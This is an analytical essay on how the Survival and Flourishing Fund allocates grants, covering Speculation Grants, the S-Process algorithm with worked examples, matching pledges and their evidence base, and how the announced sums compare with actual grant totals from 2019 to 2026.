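Speculation Grants are useful because they are fast. The Main Round takes about five months from deadline to decision, while most people who ask for a Speculation Grant hear back within a month and, if approved, usually have the money within another month. A small group that needs to pay its staff in June may not survive until December. In *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, a forum discussion about a different fast-funding programme, one commenter calls Speculation Grants by far the fastest grant-making process they know of.

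Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 alone, more than all the recommended projects of 2025 received in early grants. Those two months include the Main Round's application deadline and the last day an approval could count. So the round's timetable probably drove many of the approvals, regardless of the applicants' needs.

The system is harder to defend as a way of choosing who may compete. SFF has named only 18 of its roughly 40 Speculators, and just six of those have published an email address. Anonymity can help protect Speculators from the flattery and pressure that people known to give away money attract, but it also means applicants can't tell whether anyone who understands their field has read their proposal. SFF's table of recommendations doesn't show who approved each early grant either, so outsiders can't check whether a Speculator helped a friend.

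The theme rounds make this problem worse because they have expert Recommenders but no specialised Speculators. A group restoring peatlands had to interest someone from the same pool that admits AI safety researchers, and most of the Speculators whose names are public are known for their work on AI. SFF advised Speculators to bear the new causes in mind, but this may not help much if none of them can judge peatland projects.

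Some filter is necessary. Recommenders were told to expect about 30 hours of work, or nine minutes for each of the 200 proposals if they did nothing else, and Mowshowitz says the process was already breaking down at that number. But SFF could separate admission from funding by letting Speculators admit an applicant without paying anything, and it could ask a few specialists to screen applications for each theme round. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that also uses the S-Process, goes further and lets its evaluators ignore applications outside their own fields, so a longer list of applicants doesn't mean more reading for everyone.

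## How judgements become sums of money: the S-Process

In the S-Process, each Recommender describes in advance how they would spend any amount of money. Software then simulates Tallinn handing out his money through them, a little at a time. Many other grant committees score each application and fund those with the highest average scores.

### Drawing the curves

A Recommender enters a marginal utility function for each applicant, which is a curve showing how valuable one more dollar would be, given how many dollars the applicant has already received. The curve normally slopes downwards because extra resources often make less difference once a project has plenty, as the forum post *Concave and convex altruism* explains. For example, a new laboratory's first $100,000 might pay for a researcher it needs in order to open, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for a bigger office.

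When Zvi Mowshowitz first served as a Recommender, in 2021, he had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the sum at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and an optional curvature. Without curvature, the value falls in a straight line:

value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x ÷ m)

Here v is the value of the first dollar, m is the sum at which another dollar is worth nothing, and x is what the applicant has received so far. If v is 10 and m is $200,000, the next dollar is worth 10 at the start, 5 after $100,000 and nothing after $200,000. Curvature bends this line, so a project that needs nearly all of the money before it can work might get a curve that stays high and then drops steeply near the end.

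The number 10 matters only relative to the same Recommender's other values, because the software uses a Recommender's curves only to compare that person's options with each other. If a Recommender multiplied every first-dollar value by 100, the money would go to the same places. Raising the value for just one applicant would change the distribution, because that applicant's value would stay above the others' for longer.

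In theory, a Recommender who thinks one project would do a thousand times as much good per dollar as another should enter 1,000 for the first and 1 for the second. Mowshowitz says nobody did this in 2021. The Recommenders kept their numbers within a narrow range and used them mostly to rank applicants, so the curves look more precise than the opinions they are based on.

The 2021 list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold". Any money allotted to it went back to the funders for later rounds, which let Recommenders choose to save a dollar rather than spend it on a weak project.

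### Passing the money down

Tallinn draws curves too, one for each Recommender. They show how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar, and they fall as the person directs more. The software then repeats four steps until it has allocated the whole budget:

1. It finds the Recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most.
2. It gives that Recommender a small block of money, usually $1,000.
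3. It passes the block to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that Recommender's curves.
4. It moves along the curves to allow for the new grant.

Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) describes a simpler version, in which Tallinn decides how much each Recommender can give and the Recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 at a time. The two versions would usually give similar results, although the order of turns can affect who pays for an applicant that several Recommenders like.

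A Recommender's curves count money that an applicant has already received from other Recommenders. If they didn't, six Recommenders who each thought a laboratory could use $200,000 might give it $1.2 million between them. According to Mowshowitz, each $1,000 depends partly on "where money has gone thus far". Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and has since set out to build an alternative to SFF, confirmed this in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, saying that Recommenders have to rank many more organisations than they expect to fund because other people may fund their favourites first.

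### A worked example

Suppose a Funder has $200,000 to give through two Recommenders, A and B, to three organisations, X, Y and Z. The money moves in blocks of $50,000 and every curve is a straight line.

| Whose curve | For | First dollar | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Recommender A | 10 | $400,000 |
| Funder | Recommender B | 9 | $250,000 |
| A | X | 10 | $200,000 |
| A | Y | 6 | $200,000 |
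| A | Z | 0 | – |
| B | X | 8 | $200,000 |
| B | Y | 8 | $200,000 |
| B | Z | 10 | $100,000 |

The Funder trusts A slightly more than B, so A gives the first block and chooses X. The Funder's value for A then falls to 8.75, below its value of 9 for B, so B gives the second block.

| Block | Funder's values for A and B | Who gives | Giver's values for X, Y and Z | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
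| 1 | 10 and 9 | A | 10, 6, 0 | X |
| 2 | 8.75 and 9 | B | 6, 8, 10 | Z |
| 3 | 8.75 and 7.2 | A | 7.5, 6, 0 | X |
| 4 | 7.5 and 7.2 | A | 5, 6, 0 | Y |

X ends with $100,000, and Y and Z with $50,000 each. Z gets its money even though A thinks it worthless.

If the Funder had another $50,000, the money would go through B to Y. B valued X and Y equally at the start, but X now has $100,000 and Y only $50,000, so B values the next dollar at 4 if it goes to X and 6 if it goes to Y. X moved down B's list only because of A's grants, since B gave X nothing.

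Now suppose the Funder averages the two Recommenders' curves and allocates the money by the result. The first dollar is worth 9 at X, 7 at Y and 5 at Z. The blocks go to X, Y, X and Y, in that order, so X and Y get $100,000 each and Z gets nothing. Z narrowly misses the last block, when the next dollar is worth 5.25 at Y and 5 at Z.

Large blocks make the two methods look more different than they are. With very small blocks, the results would be roughly these:

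| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | $110,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Averaging | $106,000 | $79,000 | $15,000 |

Delegation still gives Z, which has one strong supporter, more than twice as much as averaging does. Most of the difference comes from Y, which both Recommenders quite like.

### Discussion and the Funder's last word

The Recommenders revise their first numbers in meetings. Mowshowitz says that in 2024 there were three or four, each lasting three hours. In 2021, the software showed where Recommenders disagreed, and they voted on which applicants to discuss. Towards the end they could see roughly where the money would go, so they concentrated on changes that might alter the result.

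Seeing the likely result also makes the process easier to manipulate. Suppose two Recommenders with $100,000 each think the same charity is the best applicant and could use $100,000. If both are honest, they split the cost and have $50,000 each left over. But if one pretends to dislike the charity, the other pays the full $100,000, and the dishonest one can spend all of their own $100,000 on a pet project.

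Mowshowitz noticed plenty of chances to do this in 2021. He tried not to take them and believed the other Recommenders behaved well too. He suggested that the software should first fund any organisation that most Recommenders would support if they were spending the whole budget alone, so that nobody would gain by waiting for someone else to pay. Habryka relies more on the Funder, who moves last and can look for gaming and give less money to anyone who seems to be doing it.

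The Funder's trust can greatly affect how much money a Recommender directs. In 2021, the top Recommender directed about twice as much as the bottom one. In 2025, the average Freedom Recommender directed nearly eight times as much as the average Fairness Recommender.

Going last also lets the Funder decide how much to spend after seeing what it would fund. In conversation with Chen, Habryka describes a slider that shows which grants a budget of one, two or three million dollars would produce. A Funder who doesn't like the results can choose zero. Taking part is therefore a much smaller commitment than setting up a foundation and hoping that its staff have good judgement.

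Tallinn can also change individual sums at the end and make grants that the process did not endorse, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The published figures therefore combine the software's output with his adjustments. Recommenders may publish their own curves if they protect their colleagues' anonymity and the applicants' privacy, but outsiders would need every recommender's curves, and Tallinn's, to separate his adjustments from the software's output.

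### Why one enthusiast can be enough

SFF says the system generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited about. Its 2025 figures fit this aim. Of the 88 recommendations, 30 got all their money from the Recommenders of a single track. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, for example, received $400,000, all of it from the Main Recommenders. It therefore did not need support from all twelve Recommenders, though more than one of the six on the Main Track may have backed it.

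The rule makes sense if four things are true:

1. A few projects do far more good than the rest.
2. Reviewers often disagree about which projects those are.
3. A reviewer who is much keener than the others often knows something they don't.
4. A bad grant wastes the money spent on it but does little other harm.

Averaging would then miss some of the best opportunities, because a brilliant idea that one expert recognises and eleven people find odd would score below a decent idea that everyone finds acceptable.

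A few projects are likely to matter far more than the others. Most AI safety research will probably have little effect on whether AI goes well, while one good method or law might have a large effect. A reader who replied to Mowshowitz's *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, his account of the 2021 round, argued that funders should take bigger gambles if humanity is currently losing, but that most methods of group decision-making lead to safer choices.

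There is also good evidence that reviewers disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 had already won funding, some at a second attempt, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good proposals. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that measured agreement can fall to zero when only strong applications are considered, even if reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones. SFF's Recommenders are in a similar position, because the Speculators have already removed most of the proposals that nobody likes.

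But disagreement does not show that the enthusiast is right. Suppose a project deserves exactly 5 points out of 10, and twelve reviewers score it with random errors whose standard deviation is 2 points. Their average will probably be close to 5, while the highest score will typically be above 8. A funder who looked only at the highest score would mistake a mediocre project for an excellent one. Averaging the scores is much better than relying on the highest one if enthusiasm is mostly random error.

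The S-Process limits this problem because a Recommender who gives $300,000 to a favourite has $300,000 less for everything else, so no Recommender can champion every applicant. This gives Recommenders a good reason to think carefully, though they can still be wrong.

Some funders have tried similar rules. In its Villum Experiment programme, Denmark's Villum Foundation has used a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer choose a proposal for funding whatever the other reviewers think. Goldstein and Kearney, in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied ARPA-E, a US energy research funder whose programme directors can depart from the reviewers' average score. The directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer rated them highly, and the agency funded more uncertain and creative ideas as a result.

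These examples show that experienced funders find the enthusiast rule attractive, but they are much weaker evidence that it does more good than averaging. A proper test would compare the projects that enthusiasts chose with similar projects that an average would have chosen, probably over ten years or more, and there is little evidence of that kind. For now, the rule looks like a sensible bet if the enthusiast knows the subject well and isn't simply impressed by a good application.

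### What if the enthusiast funds something harmful?

The enthusiast rule is most dangerous when a bad grant could do harm beyond wasting money. For example, a group might publish a method for making viruses more dangerous, or run a campaign so clumsy that politicians stop listening to anyone who warns about AI.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the group will tend to act too often, because whoever most overestimates the benefits will go ahead. Suppose each of twelve Recommenders has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for an excellent one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them will want to fund it is 46 per cent. If funding required at least seven of them to make the same mistake, the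 chance would be less than one in a million.

In his account of the 2021 round, Mowshowitz complained that the process made almost no distinction between thinking a project was not very good and thinking it was terrible. In the worked example, A's curve for Z starts at 0, and it would still start at 0 if A thought Z might start a pandemic. B would still give Z $50,000.

A's only option would have been to talk B out of it, which can work. In 2021, Recommenders were planning to fund several organisations that their colleagues considered harmful, and many of those organisations ended up with nothing. Mowshowitz also mentions a stronger measure, an ultimatum, but it was only for extreme cases, and no such organisation came close enough to winning a grant to call for one.

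Discussion protects the group only if people with the relevant knowledge take part. In 2024, Mowshowitz was on the Freedom Track and could discuss projects with only two other Recommenders. An expert on the Main Track might have known what was wrong with a project but had no chance to tell him.

The 2021 rules at first let any Recommender keep a grant off the public list, although the money would still be paid. The Recommenders unanimously gave up this right because they wanted the results to be open and worried that people would take an unused veto as approval. SFF now marks a recommendation with an asterisk if a Recommender wants to disown it in public. This warns other donors, but the organisation still gets the money. Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology had asterisks in 2025, and the Charter Cities Institute had two beside its $119,000 in 2024.

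Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative numbers for harmful projects, with the results visible to everyone. SFF's descriptions of the 2024 and 2025 rounds don't mention this option. If a single negative score could block a grant, a Recommender who wrongly thought a project harmful would have as much power as one who is wrongly enthusiastic has now, and almost any ambitious project would alarm somebody. A better rule might send a proposal to Tallinn for closer review if two or three Recommenders said it could do serious harm. He can already refuse any grant, but he is more likely to notice a problem if the software flags it.

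### The simulated Recommender

By 2024, SFF had added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which follows the average of everyone's curves. Tallinn can decide how much to trust it, as he does with a real Recommender. It accounted for about 9 per cent of the money recommended in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025.

In its announcements, SFF explains how the average works but not why it wanted it. It most likely wanted to help applicants like Y in the worked example, which both Recommenders quite liked. Delegation gave Y $50,000, and averaging would have given it more. An applicant that every Recommender ranks fourth can get nothing if the money runs out after their third choices.

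Some of the results fit this explanation. In 2024, the Future Society received $97,000, the Swiss policy group Pour Demain $70,000 and Columbia University's History Lab $27,000, all from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and none from the three tracks. In 2025, the Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research organisation, $431,000 of the $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and $402,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Those three organisations received 42 per cent of its money that year. Probably many Recommenders thought well of them but few made them a top priority.

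Unlike delegation, averaging requires the Recommenders' curves to be on a common scale. In the worked example, B entered 8, 8 and 10. If B had entered 800, 800 and 1,000 instead, B's own grants would have stayed the same, but a plain average would have followed B almost entirely. SFF therefore weights the curves to give each Recommender equal influence.

Equal influence has a drawback, because Recommenders know more about some applicants than others. In 2024, Mowshowitz read most applications once, looked at a few of the links, and rated most organisations somewhere in the middle. He knew that these quick ratings would affect the average. The Synthetic Mean Recommender may therefore give one expert's careful judgement the same weight as each of eleven guesses.

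The Synthetic Mean Recommender also does not protect against harmful grants. Ovelle Bio received $108,000 from it in 2025, despite having asterisks. If scores cannot go below zero, strong supporters can raise the average a lot, but strong opponents can lower it no further than people who are merely unimpressed.

Habryka says an AI Recommender has also taken part in every round. SFF's published totals for 2024 and 2025 list no money under it.

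### How applicants could get more money

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published advice on how to win a grant. He didn't think applicants ought to behave this way, but he thought the process rewarded it, and he wanted outsiders to know what insiders could already work out. His most important tips were to apply at all, to ask for a lot of money, and to have a story that evaluators would find easy to follow.

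Asking for more worked because of the straight-line curves. An applicant keeps receiving money until its next dollar is worth less than a dollar elsewhere. If that cut-off is c, the total is:

money received = m × (1 − c ÷ v)

Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the cut-off is 5. A charity that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the Recommender that it can use $400,000, it gets $200,000, even though its work is no better. A charity that needed $200,000 therefore had to claim it could use much more. A Recommender could adjust the curvature to compensate, but Mowshowitz felt this was a hack.

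The advice to be "legible" meant making the benefits easy to see. An organisation that planned to write papers on AI policy fitted a familiar category, so Recommenders tended to accept that it would do some good. Stranger plans required more explanation. It also helped to know insiders, look competent and avoid anything that might make people uncomfortable. Mowshowitz thought these habits discouraged the projects most worth attempting, which usually fail but matter enormously if they succeed.

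Conventional projects had an advantage in 2021 because money was plentiful, even though the enthusiast rule ought to help strange projects. The round distributed $9.6 million, and Mowshowitz says that any one Recommender, given all of it, would have returned a substantial part. An applicant did not need a passionate supporter if one Recommender thought funding it was slightly better than saving the money. Recommenders therefore spent their time looking for reasons to say no, and they found fewer in conventional projects.

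By 2024, there were more than twice as many applications, and they were better. Mowshowitz knew he could not afford to fund even all of those he was most excited about, so lukewarm support now helped an application much less.

Applicants had also adapted to the process. Mowshowitz saw many requests for far more money than the organisation had ever spent, backed by tidy stories and respectable names. He went through the list again to correct for this, rewarding modest requests and marking down aggressive ones. He also gave extra weight to work that other donors would find hard to understand. He thought METR, which tests advanced AI models, was doing excellent work, but everyone knew that, so he preferred to save most of his money for groups with fewer other funding options.

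The software had also improved by then, letting Recommenders build a curve from several straight lines. They could value an organisation's first $100,000 very highly and anything beyond that at almost nothing. This removes most of the mathematical reward for an inflated request, but the request can still have a psychological effect, because a person who reads a request for $2 million may find $400,000 modest. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped slightly on average, though he knew of at least one Recommender with whom it backfired.

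SFF introduced a new incentive in 2025, when the software began to favour applicants who accepted some of their money as a matching pledge.

### Too many applications, too little time

The S-Process can only be as good as the Recommenders' opinions, many of which they form in a hurry. Mowshowitz wrote in 2021 that some applicants had received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. Usually one person looked into an organisation for a few hours at most, and many organisations got no investigation at all.

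Proper checking takes a long time. In 2021, the Recommenders found what they considered a mistake in the work of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The Alliance had averaged several experts' estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war and used that average for every future year. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 1 per cent, using the average of 10.5 per cent every year gives a 67 per cent chance of war within ten years. The correct figure is 49 per cent, because each year without war makes the lower estimate more likely.

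The group spent a good deal of its meeting time on this, and the alliance probably got less money as a result. Mowshowitz did his own calculation and concluded that the work was still very worthwhile. The alliance at first denied making a mistake. It corrected its estimate only after he had spent several hours on the phone with a member of its team, which is more time than any Recommender could give each of a hundred applicants.

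By 2024 there were well over a hundred applicants, and roughly $1 million depended on each Recommender's decisions. Mowshowitz compared the job to blitz chess. For the most promising applicants, he might manage a phone call of 30 to 60 minutes. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it. He admitted that this was unfair to outsiders and tried to correct for it, but doubted that he had done enough. Some good projects probably lost because nobody he knew had heard of them.

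Mowshowitz had proposed in 2021 that SFF pay assistants to investigate applicants, check facts and answer the Recommenders' questions. One reader of his post had long hoped that volunteer grantmakers would try this. It is a good idea, because better information about even a few large grants could easily be worth the expense. If four assistants cost $400,000 in total, that would be little more than 1 per cent of what SFF recommended in 2025. Mowshowitz worried, though, that assistants might push decisions further towards whatever is easy to check.

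In its 2026 rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts that Recommenders can only skim most applications. Habryka thinks even skimming is too much to ask, and in Chen's conversation he calls it insane to want every Recommender to read every application. He would rather let them specialise.

He is right about most of the money, because the enthusiast rule needs only one well-informed person to study a project carefully, and twelve specialists would find more good projects than twelve people skimming the same 200 forms. The Synthetic Mean Recommender is the exception, since it gives equal influence to people who have barely looked at a project. SFF could let Recommenders enter "no opinion" on an applicant and leave them out of that applicant's average. A biologist and a lawyer could then each ignore half the list without causing any applicant to lose a grant.

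## Matching pledges: money that depends on other donors

Applicants who ask for a matching pledge choose its rate, from 0.25 to 4 dollars of Tallinn's money for every dollar that other donors give. To claim all of a $300,000 pledge, an organisation must raise $600,000 at a rate of 0.5, $300,000 at a rate of 1, or $100,000 at a rate of 3. If it raises half of the required amount, it gets half of the pledge.

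The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025 and kept them in 2026. Its 2026 list shows them separately from ordinary grants. For example, the AI & Democracy Foundation is listed with a $338,000 grant and a $16,000 matching pledge that depends on other donors.

Matching pledges are optional. Applicants who want one also name a baseline sum to receive unconditionally, a target for outside donations and a deadline. The recommended money goes first to the baseline and then to the pledge, and anything left over is also unconditional. Suppose the Prague group asked for a baseline of $120,000 and a dollar-for-dollar match on up to $80,000 of donations. If the round recommends $200,000 and the group has already received $60,000 from a Speculator, it gets another $60,000 outright and up to $80,000 more to match what it raises from other donors.

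### Why accepting a pledge raises an applicant's score

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the software allocates the money twice. The first time, it ignores matching. It then works out a "leverage multiplier" for each applicant:

multiplier = value of the grant plus the expected outside donations ÷ value of the grant alone

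The software multiplies every Recommender's curve for that applicant by this number and allocates the money again. An applicant without a pledge has a multiplier of 1.

For example, suppose a Recommender's curve for a laboratory starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000, and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5. Without matching, the laboratory gets $200,000. Now suppose the laboratory offers to take $100,000 as a pledge, and the software projects that it will claim the full amount.

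| Rate | Outside money needed | Multiplier | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $25,000 | 1.08 | $214,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | 1.25 | $240,000 |
| 0.25 | $400,000 | 1.33 | $250,000 |

Lower rates earn a bigger boost because the laboratory has to raise more, but they are also riskier. At a rate of 1, the laboratory gets $240,000 from Tallinn if it meets its target but only $140,000 if it raises nothing, which is $60,000 less than if it had never asked for a pledge.

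The multiplier treats all the outside money as a result of the pledge. It allows for the chance that an organisation will fail to raise enough, but not for the chance that donors would have given the same amount anyway. If they would have, the pledge attracts no new money, and the laboratory's extra $40,000 is money that other applicants would have received or Tallinn would have kept.

SFF's rules make this mistake more likely. A donation counts toward the match if it arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor promised it months earlier or has never heard of the pledge. The donor can be a large foundation or a member of the public. Applicants can exclude their regular supporters from the match, but they don't have to.

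FAR AI's 2025 pledge, for example, was worth $719,000 at a rate of 0.25, so FAR AI needed about $2.9 million from other donors to claim all of it. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters. Unless FAR AI had excluded those funders, it could have claimed the whole pledge without any new donors if a tenth of that money arrived at the right time.

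The rules may be stricter for the 2026 pledges because of Moskovitz. Donations don't count if they come directly or indirectly from any Funder of the round. If SFF treats Moskovitz as a Funder, his gifts won't count, and grants from Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of his money, might not count either. Many AI safety groups would then need matching donations from someone other than their largest supporter.

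### What happened to the 2025 pledges?

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made $9.71 million of its $34.33 million in recommendations, or about 28 per cent, conditional on matching. Speculators had already approved $0.88 million of that on the same condition. The other $8.83 million was divided among 29 pledges, so about a third of the 88 recommendations included one.

The 29 recipients would have needed about $15.4 million from other donors to claim that $8.83 million in full. Twenty-two of them chose a matching rate of 1. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure chose the lowest rate, 0.25, and together would have needed $9.1 million of the $15.4 million.

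The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026. SFF does not appear to have published how much the 29 organisations claimed, but some of their fundraisers provide partial information.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had the largest pledge, worth $1.6 million including its early grant, at a matching rate of 1. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $1,802,437 and secured the full match. Donors had given $514,853 before Christmas Day, and they gave $582,427 on 31 December, the last day that counted towards the match. About 350 people or organisations gave, including 195 new donors who supplied 38 per cent of the money.

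Those results seem to favor matching, but many of the new donors might have given without it. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and two of its leaders had just published a bestselling book about the danger of AI. Charities also often receive a lot of their donations at the end of December, when American donors are trying to reduce that year's taxes.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, received a less generous matching offer. It had applied for a rate of 0.25 but told donors that the real rate was 0.125. Tallinn had earlier helped it pay a legal settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and was recovering part of that money by paying only half of any later grant recommended for it. At the lower rate, Lightcone had to raise $2.6 million to receive $325,000 in matching funds.

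Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), a donation page, shows $1,457,155 raised. If all of that was eligible for matching, Tallinn would have contributed about $182,000, just over half of the maximum. The true figure could be higher, because Lightcone also accepted donations by other routes.

AI Safety Camp had a matching pledge of $110,000. In an appeal before the 31 March 2026 deadline, it said that up to $50,000 of the match remained, so it had probably raised enough to claim more than half. Palisade Research, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, could get up to $1,133,000 in matching funds, and in December 2025 it had enough money to last about seven months (Palisade Research, 2025).

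### Is the match real?

A charity misleads donors if it says their gifts will be doubled when it would get the matching money anyway. SFF's pledges don't mislead donors in this way. MIRI (2025) told donors in its December appeal that it would receive the grant only if they matched it, and unclaimed money goes back to Tallinn.

But Tallinn can then give that money to something else, and he would probably spend most of it on AI safety anyway, so the match mainly changes which group gets it. A donor who thinks MIRI is much better than the alternatives therefore has a good reason to care about the match, while one who simply wants more money for AI safety has less.

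A match can also depend on donors' combined gifts without depending on any single gift. MIRI raised about $200,000 more than it needed for the full match, so it would still have received all the matching money if any one $1,000 donor had given nothing. Nobody could have known this beforehand. By MIRI's later count, it was still about $380,000 short at the end of 30 December, so a donor that evening could reasonably have expected to unlock some of Tallinn's money.

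Large donors make the effect even harder to predict. In January 2026, an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraiser, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. Either gift would have used up the entire match if it had arrived a few weeks earlier, and the smaller donations would then have brought in no matching money. A charity that says "every dollar is matched" should tell donors if it expects a large gift before the deadline.

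### Do matches persuade people to give?

SFF says that matching challenges are an effective way to raise money. The experimental evidence is more mixed.

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), the economists Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal political charity in the United States. A third got an ordinary appeal. The rest were told that another donor would add one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The match offer increased donations per letter by 19 per cent, not counting the matching money. Offering two or three dollars worked no better than offering one.

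A 19 per cent increase is useful to a charity, but it is far less than SFF's multiplier implies. If people would have given $100 without a match and give $119 with one, the match caused only $19 of the $119, or about 16 per cent. If AI safety donors behaved the same way, a pledge that matched $100,000 in donations would have caused only about $16,000 of that money to be given.

Later experiments give even less support for matching. For *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011), Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors to another charity and offered some of them a match of either one dollar or a third of a dollar for each dollar given. They found only weak evidence that either offer worked. Active supporters tended to give more when offered a match, while people who had stopped giving gave the same or less. This is discouraging for groups that chose SFF's lowest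 rate and hoped to win back old supporters.

Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested an alternative to matching in *Matched fundraising* (2011). They worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which wrote to its audience about a charitable project. Some letters offered to match donations, while others only announced that a generous donor had already given €60,000. The announcement alone raised the most from the public. If AI safety donors respond the same way, SFF could attract more outside money by making an ordinary grant early and letting the organisation advertise it.

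A match might also take donations away from other good causes, though the evidence on this is more encouraging. In *Does fundraising create new giving?* (2017), Jonathan Meer studied DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for money for their classrooms. Requests that qualified for a match received more, and similar requests without one did not receive less. But AI safety has far fewer donors than American schools do, and many of them choose between the same few dozen groups, so a match for one group may be more likely to take donations from another.

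Most of these experiments tested small gifts from the general public. Someone who gives $50,000 to an AI safety group may spend hours comparing options, and may respond to a match much more than small donors do or discount it entirely. The experiments don't show which is more common, but they still give SFF a good reason not to assume that a pledge causes all the donations it matches.

### Are more independent grantees worth the trouble?

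Besides raising more money this year, SFF wants its grantees to have more donors so that they depend less on the S-Process. This is sensible because a group that relies on Tallinn for most of its budget may have to close if next year's Recommenders dislike its work. MIRI's 195 new donors could be valuable for years, even if the match persuaded only some of them to give.

A match doesn't always create lasting support. In *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (2007), Stephan Meier found that more University of Zurich students gave to the university's social funds while a donor was matching their gifts, but fewer gave after the match ended. SFF could learn whether its own pledges have this problem by asking grantees how many of their new donors give again the following year.

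SFF also wants to defer partly to other donors about how much an organisation should get. This makes sense even if a pledge attracts no new money. If 200 well-informed people give to a laboratory, they may know something that the Recommenders missed while skimming. But fame, rich friends and a talent for writing appeals can also raise fundraising totals without making the research better.

To claim a pledge, an organisation has to collect contact details from donors, send SFF copies of their receipts after each quarter and wait for SFF to verify the donations. AI Safety Camp, for example, asked donors who gave through one funding site to email their receipts and agree that SFF could contact them. This work is hardest for small groups without a fundraising team, such as a group of three researchers, because one of them has to take time away from research to do it.

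SFF also sets a $10,000 minimum for each quarterly payment of matching funds. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, had a pledge of $26,000 and had to raise at least $10,000 to receive any of it. On a strict reading of the rules, a group with a matching rate of 1 that raised $9,000 in each of two quarters would get nothing, while one that raised $18,000 in a single quarter would get $18,000.

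Applicants can avoid all this by not asking for a pledge, but they may then lose money to competitors that accept one, because the S-Process raises those competitors' scores. This favours organisations that already know how to raise money, which often need SFF least.

SFF could keep the programme and make the boost fairer by counting only the share of outside donations that a pledge is likely to cause. It could start with a cautious guess of 20 or 30 per cent and revise it after surveying donors. It could also refuse to match money that a donor had promised before the announcement.

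SFF already has a simpler way to help groups that are bad at fundraising attract other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends funding beyond what Tallinn provided, so that other donors can find organisations that still need money. Donors can use the list without sending anyone a receipt, and a small laboratory can benefit without running a campaign.

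## Announced sums and actual grants, 2019 to 2026

SFF usually gives away more than it announces. It published both an estimate and a result for twelve rounds between late 2019 and 2025. Grants exceeded the top of the estimate in nine of those rounds and never fell below the bottom. The 2026 Main Round exceeded its estimate by a wider margin than any of the twelve.

### Thirteen rounds and their estimates

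The figures below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements. H1 and H2 stand for the first and second halves of the year.

| Round | Estimate | Outcome | Against the top of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million | 0.5% over |
| 2020 H1 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million | 21% over |
| 2020 H2 | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million | 21% over |
| 2021 H1 | $9–10 million | $9.76 million | within |
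| 2021 H2 | $8–12 million | $9.61 million | within |
| 2022 H1 | $5–10 million | $8.06 million | within |
| 2022 H2 | $8 million | $10 million | 25% over |
| 2023 H1 | $10 million | $21 million | 110% over |
| 2023 H2 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million | 1% over |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | 32% over |
| 2024, AI hardware | $1–4 million | $4.1 million | 3% over |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million | 75% over |
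| 2026 Main Round | $14–28 million | $63.64 million | 127% over |

Three of the overshoots are too small to matter, including those of the 2024 hardware round ($100,000) and the late-2019 round ($10,000). The late-2019 overshoot is also doubtful, because the round's total is given as $2.01 million but the grants SFF lists for it add up to only $0.92 million. The total may also cover the previous round, for which SFF lists another $0.88 million.

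The second round of 2023 passed $21 million only because Tallinn asked SFF to include $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that made grants quickly. Excluding that money, the round gave $11.67 million, near the bottom of its range.

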